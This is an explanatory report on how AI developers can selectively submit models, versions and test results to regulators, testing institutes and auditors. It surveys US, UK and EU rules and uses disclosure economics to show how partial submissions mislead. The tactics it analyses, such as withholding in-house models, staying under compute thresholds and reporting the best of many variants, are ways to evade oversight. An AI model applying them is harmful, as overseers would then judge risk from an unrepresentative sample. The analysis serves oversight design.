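# Selective submission of AI models and evaluations to oversight bodies

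## What developers submit, to whom, and where they can choose

Selective submission means choosing to give an oversight body only some of the relevant AI models, products or test results. An oversight body here is anyone who judges a developer's systems from outside: a regulator, a government testing institute, an auditor, or a company's investors and the officials who regulate what the company tells investors. A developer can submit a few accurate reports and still give the reader a false picture, because the reader doesn't know what was left out.

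A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, in practice a very large file of numbers adjusted during training. Developers build or tune several variants of a model side by side and usually release one. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version. A product name is less specific, because a company can switch it to a new snapshot overnight. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) tracks "deepseek-chat", the name programmers use to access the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

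An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of what it will do when someone asks. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed the main kinds when it set out its methods: question sets that a computer can score, red-teaming, in which experts try to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much more a model helps a person do harm than a web search does, and trials in which the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task.

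Regulators receive what the rules of their jurisdiction require developers to file. Government testing institutes mostly work by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is not a regulator and tests leading models before and after launch with the companies' permission. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026. Auditors are private experts whom a company allows to see its non-public records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe early pilots of these audits and expect investors, insurers and policymakers to rely on the results.

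### Five places where choice enters

**Developers can leave a whole model out of outside testing.** A company can train a model, use it in-house to write code and run experiments, and never release it, so a testing scheme that starts at release never covers it. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. More than a year later, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) still found limited outside oversight of such models in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. A model intended for release can also go untested, because testing by CAISI is voluntary. The Next Web noted that a company that discovered dangerous capabilities in its model could legally decline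 to submit it.

**A developer can give one oversight body access to a model and withhold it from another.** The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September Anthropic gave a later version, Mythos 5.1, to American testers but not to British ones. The UK institute knew which model it had not received, but when a developer shares a model with nobody, outsiders don't know what they are missing.

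**The developer picks one variant from many.** Suppose a lender trains hundreds of credit-scoring models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual applicants. To defend a particular refusal, the lender can search them for a model that refuses that applicant. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first chose a reference model as a good-faith analyst would, taking the best scorer from a standard search of several hundred candidates. They then trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision with an error within 1% of the reference model's. Such a model existed for 38.4% of defendants in a dataset on rearrest and 48.5% of applicants in a small German credit dataset, but only 4.6% of people in a set of US census records. Further checks on accuracy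 and fairness lowered these figures to 22.9%, 35.0% and 3.4%.

These were small prediction models working on tables of data, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots. The result about auditing probably carries over. The model that the lender submits is genuine, so everything will match if an auditor queries it, or even retrains it from the disclosed data and code. But the auditor doesn't have the other models the lender could have submitted.

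**Developers can choose which test results to report.** They can test a model before adding safety measures, to learn the worst it could do, and again afterwards, to learn whether the measures work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that most companies report only one of the two. The researchers' own tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o showed that the model had strong dangerous capabilities and also complied with many harmful requests. Neither kind of test alone would have shown both problems.

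**The version tested can differ from the version in use.** The UK institute first examined an early build of Mythos Preview that was substantially weaker than the final one, according to the commentator Zvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints, which are saved states of an unfinished model, and the final launch candidates, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records. Even when the final version is tested, the public may be unable to verify that it is the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model currently in use is the one in the safety report.

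A mismatch between the version tested and the version released can overstate danger as well as hide it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, some of the dangerous-capability scores in Anthropic's reports are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes deliberately give CAISI versions with the safety guardrails turned down, so that its staff can probe the underlying model.

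### Correctness, completeness and the missing denominator

Any submission can be judged on correctness, meaning that the material is true and describes the model it claims to describe, and on completeness, meaning that everything that should have arrived did. This pairing comes from nuclear inspection, and financial auditors make much the same distinction. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines completeness as the claim that all transactions and accounts that should be in the financial statements are in them. It requires auditors to test both the accuracy and the completeness of information the company produced, or else the company's controls over both.

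A made-up example shows how far the two can differ. A developer has twelve models, which can be tested on 100 hacking tasks. A higher score means a more dangerous model.

| Models | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Four public chat models | 4, 6, 7, 11 | Yes |
| Three versions tuned for customers | 9, 12, 15 | No |
| Two previews for business partners | 18, 22 | No |
| Three research models for in-house use | 31, 48, 63 | No |

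The developer submits reports on four of its twelve models. A government tester reruns the test on those four, gets the same scores, and concludes that this developer's models solve about 7 tasks on average and 11 at worst. Across all twelve models, the average is 20.5 and the worst is 63, from a model that the company's staff use every day. Every statement in the four reports is true, but the tester wrongly assumed that the four models were representative of all twelve.

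Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of treating a finding about a developer's flagship model as representative of the whole company. They point out that a developer rarely runs a single model. It keeps checkpoints, variants, research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship can be sound and still mislead anyone who applies it to these other systems.

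Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor who tests specific items because they look important or suspicious cannot project the results onto the whole population. In the example, the developer selected the models instead of the auditor, which is worse because the developer already knew the scores. Of the 495 ways to pick four models from twelve, only five produce a set with no score above 11.

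The tester could instead draw four models at random, which would give a fair estimate of the average score. This would be less useful for finding the worst case, because two times in three the draw would miss the model that scored 63. The tester would also need a list of models to draw from.

That list is the inventory, the full set of models, versions and evaluations that exist. Without it, the tester in the example can count four reports but cannot tell whether those are all of them or four of twelve. Rerunning the tests more carefully doesn't help, because the tester can only rerun them on models it already has.

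Completeness is measured against what the rule in force requires a developer to submit, which may be less than everything it has. If the rule applies only to public releases, the made-up developer submitted four out of four, and any complaint should be about the rule. If the rule also covers in-house models and partner previews but exempts customer versions, the developer submitted four out of nine. In both cases, someone has to go through the full list and decide which items the rule covers. When only the developer has the list, the developer makes that decision and nobody else can check it.

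It can also be hard to say what counts as one item. Brundage and colleagues stress that the same snapshot can carry different risks depending on its instructions, filters and the tools it can access. An honest developer might therefore be unsure whether it has twelve systems or several hundred. An inventory of models alone would not be enough, because a developer could submit every model and still leave out the test runs that went badly.

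### What selective submission is not

A developer that falsifies a result, for example by changing a 63 to an 11, makes a false statement about a particular model, and anyone with access to that model can rerun the test and find out. Chou and colleagues assume that developers will mostly avoid this because the penalties can be severe, and that choosing selectively which model to submit is safer because a company can document it as "model search". They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes prediction models in fields such as insurance, hiring and credit. Every field required some documentation, but none required developers to commit in advance to a plan for choosing a model, though some researchers volunteer to do so.

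The line between selection and fabrication is not always clear. Chou and colleagues also tried editing a finished model's parameters so that its decision on one person flipped while every other scored prediction stayed the same. An auditor who can only query such a model sees its real outputs and doesn't notice the edit, but a review of the code and training data would expose it. This is closer to fabrication than to selection, because no ordinary training run produced the model. An omission can also become a falsehood if the developer later signs a statement that its list is complete.

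Weak testing is a separate problem from selective submission. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, because the score depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Tests with few questions also give imprecise scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department for an international network of government testers, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. A rival's score of 87% is therefore weak evidence that the rival is better. A developer could submit every model and every result and still mislead people with weak tests, and an inventory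 of what exists would not prevent this. The two problems overlap when a developer runs both a low-budget test and a higher-budget one and submits only the low-budget result.

A developer or tester may properly hold back some material. ISED's post lists hazardous datasets (on weapons or cyberattacks, for instance), the methods that broke a model's safeguards, and test questions that would become useless if they leaked into the training data of later models. The public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments get more, and the developer may need all of it to fix the fault. Confusingly, the post recommends this under the name "selective disclosure".

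If a developer reports that it ran a biology test and describes it in outline but withholds the questions, readers know roughly how much is missing, and a regulator can ask for the rest under seal. If the developer never mentions the test, a regulator won't know to ask about it. The existence of an unreleased model may itself be commercially sensitive, but that is mainly a reason to keep it from the public and competitors. It is a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound to confidentiality.

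### Ordinary reasons for a partial submission

The points so far apply whatever the developer's motive, and a partial submission often has an ordinary explanation. Some models are irrelevant to the question, such as a small translation model in a review of biological risk. Cost is another reason. When the UK institute warned about cheap tests, it acknowledged that the most informative ones may be expensive.

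Security concerns can also be a reason to withhold a model from an oversight body, and the decision may then not be entirely the developer's. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute, a senior official said the US government wanted to review them and secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

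Even if every developer had submitted everything in early 2024, the AI Safety Institute could not have tested it all. It had about two dozen researchers and said publicly that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power went into training them and how widely people would be able to use them.

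## What laws and agreements require developers to submit

A developer that leaves a model out of its submissions breaks a rule only if the rule covers that model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have binding laws on the most powerful models, while the US federal government and the UK rely on agreements that companies can decline. The binding laws mostly identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26.

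| Regime | What the developer submits | Trigger | Who decides whether a model counts | Models used only in-house | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (US) | Access to a model | Agreement with the company | Developer and CAISI | Possible; CAISI has tested unreleased models | CAISI and other federal evaluators | None announced |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Access for up to 30 days | Strong hacking ability on classified tests | The NSA's director sets the bar; the developer chooses whether to come forward | Only ahead of a planned release | Federal agencies | None |
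| White House accord (US) | An outside auditor's access to safety controls | Signing the accord | Developer | Controls apply during training too | Auditor and company board | None |
| California SB 53 | Public model report; summaries of internal-use risk | Over 10^26 operations, then release or substantial change | Developer | Yes, in periodic summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
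| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a statement identifying the company | As in California | Developer | Yes, in periodic summaries | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | Yes, in periodic summaries | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
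| UK testing | Access to a model | Agreement with the company | Developer | Possible | AI Security Institute | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Notification; model report from companies that signed the code of practice | Over 10^25 operations | Developer counts; the Commission can overrule | Mostly no | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
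| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Registration and documentation | Use in a listed field such as hiring | Developer, open to challenge | Yes, if staff use the system in a listed field | EU database; national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Agreements that a company can decline

CAISI's agreements with five companies cover some models before their public release. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the announcement doesn't give the number of models the five companies built over the same period, or a rule for which ones they should offer.

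The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

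The order sets thirty days as the maximum period of access, so two days would also comply. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes this period as coming before release, but the order places it before release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public might get the model much later. The order also covers only hacking, so a model with alarming biology skills but mediocre hacking skills would fall outside it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders who learn that a company withheld a model cannot tell whether it would have qualified.

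Lawyers at WilmerHale read the order as giving the government no veto over a launch. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, they also expect that its terms may be added to federal purchasing rules. If that happens, a company that sells to the government will have more to lose by declining.

Agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework, and a White House official told Semafor that they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the day of the official briefing, and the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it, but no public version seems to have appeared since. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might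 have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Without a public version, nobody outside the process can say what complete participation would involve.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the companies that signed it submit to auditors they hire themselves. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

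The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is less firm about the boards, which "will aim" to review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

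The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing method. So each company picks its own auditor and, as far as the published terms go, can agree with that auditor on which models to examine.

No UK statute requires developers to submit models for testing, so Anthropic could lawfully withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute there.

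### Three state laws on one template

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York and Illinois then adopted laws with closely matching definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

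California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A smaller company only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It could test a model for weapons risk, get a worrying score, and still publish a compliant report without any test results. The penalty clause applies only to the larger companies.

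Even a large developer makes several decisions that determine whether it must file a report. One is whether to treat access to a model as deployment. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a model to twenty business partners to find security flaws in their own software looks like deployment, but a developer that called the same arrangement a trial could argue that no report was due.

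Large developers also decide when they have modified a model enough to require a new report. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they make this decision, and breaking their own framework is a violation. A company therefore can't quietly apply a looser standard to an awkward update, but it can set a lenient standard from the start.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but the state must agree to any alternative schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

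This requirement goes beyond testing at release, but developers submit a summary of assessments rather than a list of models. Suppose a company runs four powerful models in-house and has assessed one of them. It can send one summary, and the office has no independent way to learn about the other three. The company's framework must cover internal risk, so skipping three assessments might well breach it, but someone would have to know the three models exist to detect the breach. Employees who assess such risks might know, and the California law protects those who report a violation to the attorney general.

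New York comes closest to requiring an inventory of models. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not its models. The statement must also contain whatever else the state office requires, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write rules for additional reporting. A field for every model above the threshold would be a small addition to the form. The office can already fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

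Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the significant step beyond the other two states. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The audit report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The audit tests compliance with the law, so it doesn't cover models below the threshold, although the auditor may want to see the training records that place a model there. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to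 a summary of the act by the software vendor Carahsoft.

All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition probably covers some selective reporting. For example, a developer would be taking a legal risk if it tested only its weakest models and announced that "our models" show no serious hacking ability. The prohibition doesn't apply if the developer says nothing about a model.

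### How the thresholds count computing power

Developers calculate the total themselves. In all three states, it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. These later stages can push a model over the threshold. If a base model took 8×10^25 operations and the developer then used 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law applies.

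If the developer instead makes two specialised models from the same base and spends 1.5×10^25 operations on each, each model comes to 9.5×10^25 and the law covers neither, although the developer has again spent 1.1×10^26 in total. The definitions also don't explicitly mention computing power spent on producing training material. A small model can learn from worked answers written by a large one, and so gain some of the large model's ability with far fewer counted operations.

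The threshold may already miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted operations as the statutes do, most of that year's Claude models are not frontier models under California, New York or Illinois law, and Anthropic does not have to produce transparency reports on them. It is not certain that he did, since his figures might leave out some of the later training that the laws include.

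 Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but on this reading it does so by choice.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider relying on those estimates would have wrongly thought that the state laws covered some models. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. One criterion is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

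A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but that does not bring its other models under the reporting duties. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A firm that downloads a powerful model and trains it a little further is probably not a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on the computing power the firm itself used.

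A trigger based on ability, like the one in the June order, would track danger more closely than one based on computing power. But no one knows what a model can do until it is tested, and at that stage only the developer has it. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, so it is a convenient trigger despite being a poor measure of danger.

### Notification and self-assessment in the European Union

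The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) count operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data toward the total. The provider of a model trained with 9×10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the Commission, even though none of the three state laws would cover the model.

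A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk. This list is the closest thing to an inventory in any of these regimes, although it still depends heavily on developers' own counts. It also has gaps for in-house models. According to the recitals, the duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

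The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out what happens after notification. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.

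This is reasonable because repeating a full evaluation for every small revision would take up the time of scarce testers. But the developer makes the comparison first, largely with its own tests. If it has run ten comparisons and nine favour the new model, the AI Office needs to see the one that does not.

The Act leaves an even larger judgement to providers of AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education. These systems are normally "high-risk", which places heavy duties on their providers. But a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. It cannot do so if the system profiles people. A provider that reaches this conclusion must write down its reasoning, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

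The registration makes the exemption visible to the authorities. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, would have abolished the registration requirement. Member states' governments restored it in their negotiating position, and the amendment in force since July 2026 appears to keep it. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so the database will probably contain few such entries before then.

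### Rules about the chosen model and not the search

Rules on high-stakes AI mostly concern the model that a developer ends up using. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found none that required a developer to file its search plan in advance.

Some of these rules give an outsider deep access to the chosen model. California's rules on car insurance pricing guarantee the regulator the model or its formula, and in some cases the regulator may also get the training data. By contrast, one set of US guidelines for forensic DNA software leaves the review to the organisation itself. The EU's rules for high-risk AI guarantee documentation, with the model and its training data available on request or in some cases.

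The researchers searched with the help of a language model and then read the documents themselves, so they may have missed a rule. Still, finding no such requirement across so many fields is fairly strong evidence that it is rare. They also accept that a plan filed in advance suits a one-off analysis better than a product that changes every few weeks. For such products, they recommend that companies keep dated versions so that a disputed decision can be checked against the model that made it.

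### One developer under every regime

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and five models. It operates in all three states, sells in the EU and has signed the EU code.

| Model | Training operations | US federal and UK testers | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, on public sale | 3×10^26 | Nothing required by law | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | Notification and a model report |
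| Minor update to the flagship | 3.01×10^26 | Nothing required by law | Nothing, if the developer's own criteria treat it as minor | No new notification; possibly lighter treatment under the code |
| Hacking model for 20 American partners | 9×10^25 | Nothing required by law | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer also supplies it in the EU |
| Research model for staff only | 4×10^26 | Nothing required by law | Confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Probably nothing |
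| Small open-weight model | 2×10^24 | Nothing required by law | Nothing | No notification; a public summary of the training data |

The flagship is the only one of the five that must have a public report on its risks. The developer has discretion over the update. The update added only about 0.3% to the training total, but a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so the amount of training in an update is a poor measure of how much the model changed.

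The hacking model is the most worrying omission. The June order was meant to get models like it submitted, yet the developer can lawfully withhold it from the NSA's tests, from all three states and, if it has no European customers, from the Commission. If the model broke into a hospital network and caused $2 billion in damage, California's law would encourage the developer to report the incident but would not require it, because the model is not a frontier model. Another 1.1×10^25 operations of training would bring it under the state laws, but a developer that tracks its total can stop before that point.

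The research model took the most computing power of the five, yet the states learn about it only through whatever assessments the developer has made. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask to see the material behind the summary. The developer submits almost nothing for the small open-weight model, but this is the least troubling gap because any tester can download the model.

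## When withholding pays: economic theory and laboratory tests

A developer that may lawfully stay silent about a model or a test still has to consider how its silence will look. If everyone judging it assumes the worst about whatever is missing, it gains nothing by withholding. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly in settings where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Here the seller is an AI developer, the buyer is an oversight body, and the price is whatever the developer wants from it, such as approval, investment or being left alone.

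### Why silence should look like bad news

Suppose five developers run the same safety test, and each model gets a different grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each developer can publish its grade or stay silent, but it can't lie. The regulator knows there is one model at each grade but not which silent developer has which grade, so it treats each of them as having the average grade of the silent group.

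| Grades still silent | What the regulator expects of a silent model | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developer with grade 3 has no reason to publish at the start, because silence earns it a 3. Once the two better developers have published, silence earns it only a 2, so it publishes too. In the end only the worst developer stays silent, so the regulator can infer its grade.

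Economists call this process unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), traces the result to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The result implies that a law forcing firms to disclose would be a waste of money. But according to the survey, it assumes that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality and can disclose it for free, and that rival sellers don't react to one another. It also assumes that buyers all want the same thing, will pay for any improvement, know how quality varies across the market, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

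Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI. A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator and impress a military customer, so it isn't clear whether a high score is good or bad. A regulator without an inventory of models doesn't know how quality varies among them. Buyers in the theory can punish silence by paying less, but a government institute that tests models by agreement might correctly guess why a developer is withholding one and still have no way to penalize the developer.

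Even the firm with the best product may prefer not to disclose its quality. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, none of which wanted to publicise long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because doing so would have hurt sales of all cigarettes. They also mention firms that withhold a good score because they fear having to publish a worse one later. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could easily reason this way.

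### Disclosure costs, and having nothing to disclose

A developer that discloses may have to pay for an outside test, or its report may give competitors useful information. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied how such disclosure costs affect unravelling.

Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and disclosing it costs c. If firms below some cut-off t stay silent, the average silent firm has quality t/2, and the buyer pays that much. A firm at the cut-off gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when t = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses.

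A buyer who knows the cost can still infer from this kind of silence that quality is below 2c. Dranove and Jin report that Jovanovic's model implies compulsory disclosure does more harm than good when cost is the only reason firms stay silent, because firms spend more on disclosure than the information is worth.

A firm may also be silent because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye introduced this possibility in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. Suppose a firm has a test result with probability q. The buyer can't tell a firm without a result from a firm that is hiding one. A firm with a result hides it if the firm's quality is below a threshold t.

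The silent group then contains two kinds of firm. A share 1 − q of all firms have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. Another share, qt, are hiding a result, and their average quality is t/2. The buyer pays the average over both groups, and a firm at the cut-off must be indifferent between this payment and its true quality t:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

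t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

| Chance that a firm has a result (q) | Firms hide results below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small chance that a firm has no result lets many other firms hide poor ones. When 96% of firms have a result, a firm can still hide anything below 1/6, because the other 4% are silent only because they have nothing to disclose. The buyer values every silent firm at 1/6, which is right for almost none of them. Firms hiding a result average 1/12, while those without one average 1/2.

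A regulator who doesn't know which tests developers ran is in the same position as this buyer, and probably a worse one, because the regulator also has to guess q. Suppose 96% of firms have a result but the regulator believes that only 75% do. The regulator will value silent firms at 1/3. Firms that know this will hide any result below 1/3, and the true average for silent firms will be about 0.20.

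Outsiders will be able to guess more accurately about withheld results for some tests than for others. If nearly every developer runs a standard hacking test, a report without a hacking score looks suspicious. But if a developer invents an unusual test of whether its model deceives users, outsiders won't expect a result, so the developer can leave it out without raising suspicion.

A reliable list of the tests each developer has run, even without scores, would stop firms from falsely claiming that they hadn't run a test. For firms listed as having run it, q would be 1, and unravelling would start again. Firms that really hadn't run the test would benefit because the buyer would raise its valuation of them, from 1/6 to 1/2 in the 96% example.

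### Testing ten variants and reporting one

So far each firm has had one result at most. A developer with many results doesn't need to stay silent, because it can publish a good one.

Suppose a developer tests N variants of equal true quality, whose scores differ only by luck and follow a normal distribution. The best score is below some value x only if all N scores are. A single score is below x with probability Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x, so N independent scores are all below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ. Averaging over this distribution, which for most N must be done numerically, puts the expected best of ten about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of twenty about 1.87. If the standard deviation is 4 points, a developer that reports the best of ten gains about 6 points on average without improving anything.

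Pass/fail tests are even easier to beat. If ten variants of an unsafe model each independently have a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that at least one unsafe variant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% |
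| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 99.5% |

Testing several variants and submitting only one that passed makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of all developers have safe models, which pass 90% of the time, and the other half have unsafe models, which pass 10% of the time. If every developer tests once, 90% of the models that pass are safe. If every developer tests ten variants and submits one that passed, the regulator sees the same certificate, but only about 61% of the models that pass are safe.

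These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent of the others', so they overstate the gain when the variants come from the same base model and answer the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 between the variants' scores halves the expected gain from picking the best of ten, to 0.77 standard deviations. The gain can still be large in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated privately testing ten variants for one public ranking of chatbots and found that it raised the best score by about 100 points.

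Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the highest score partly means picking a better model. Suppose true quality varies among ten variants with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points (the square root of 9 + 16), and the best score will be about 7.7 points above the average. Differences in true quality make up 9/25 of the variance, so on average 2.8 of those points are real and 4.9 are luck. If an outsider retests the chosen variant on fresh questions, the 4.9 points should disappear.

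Choosing a better model is ordinary engineering, and a regulator should want developers to release the safest variant they have. Retesting the submitted variant corrects for a lucky first score, but the regulator still learns nothing about the nine variants the developer didn't submit.

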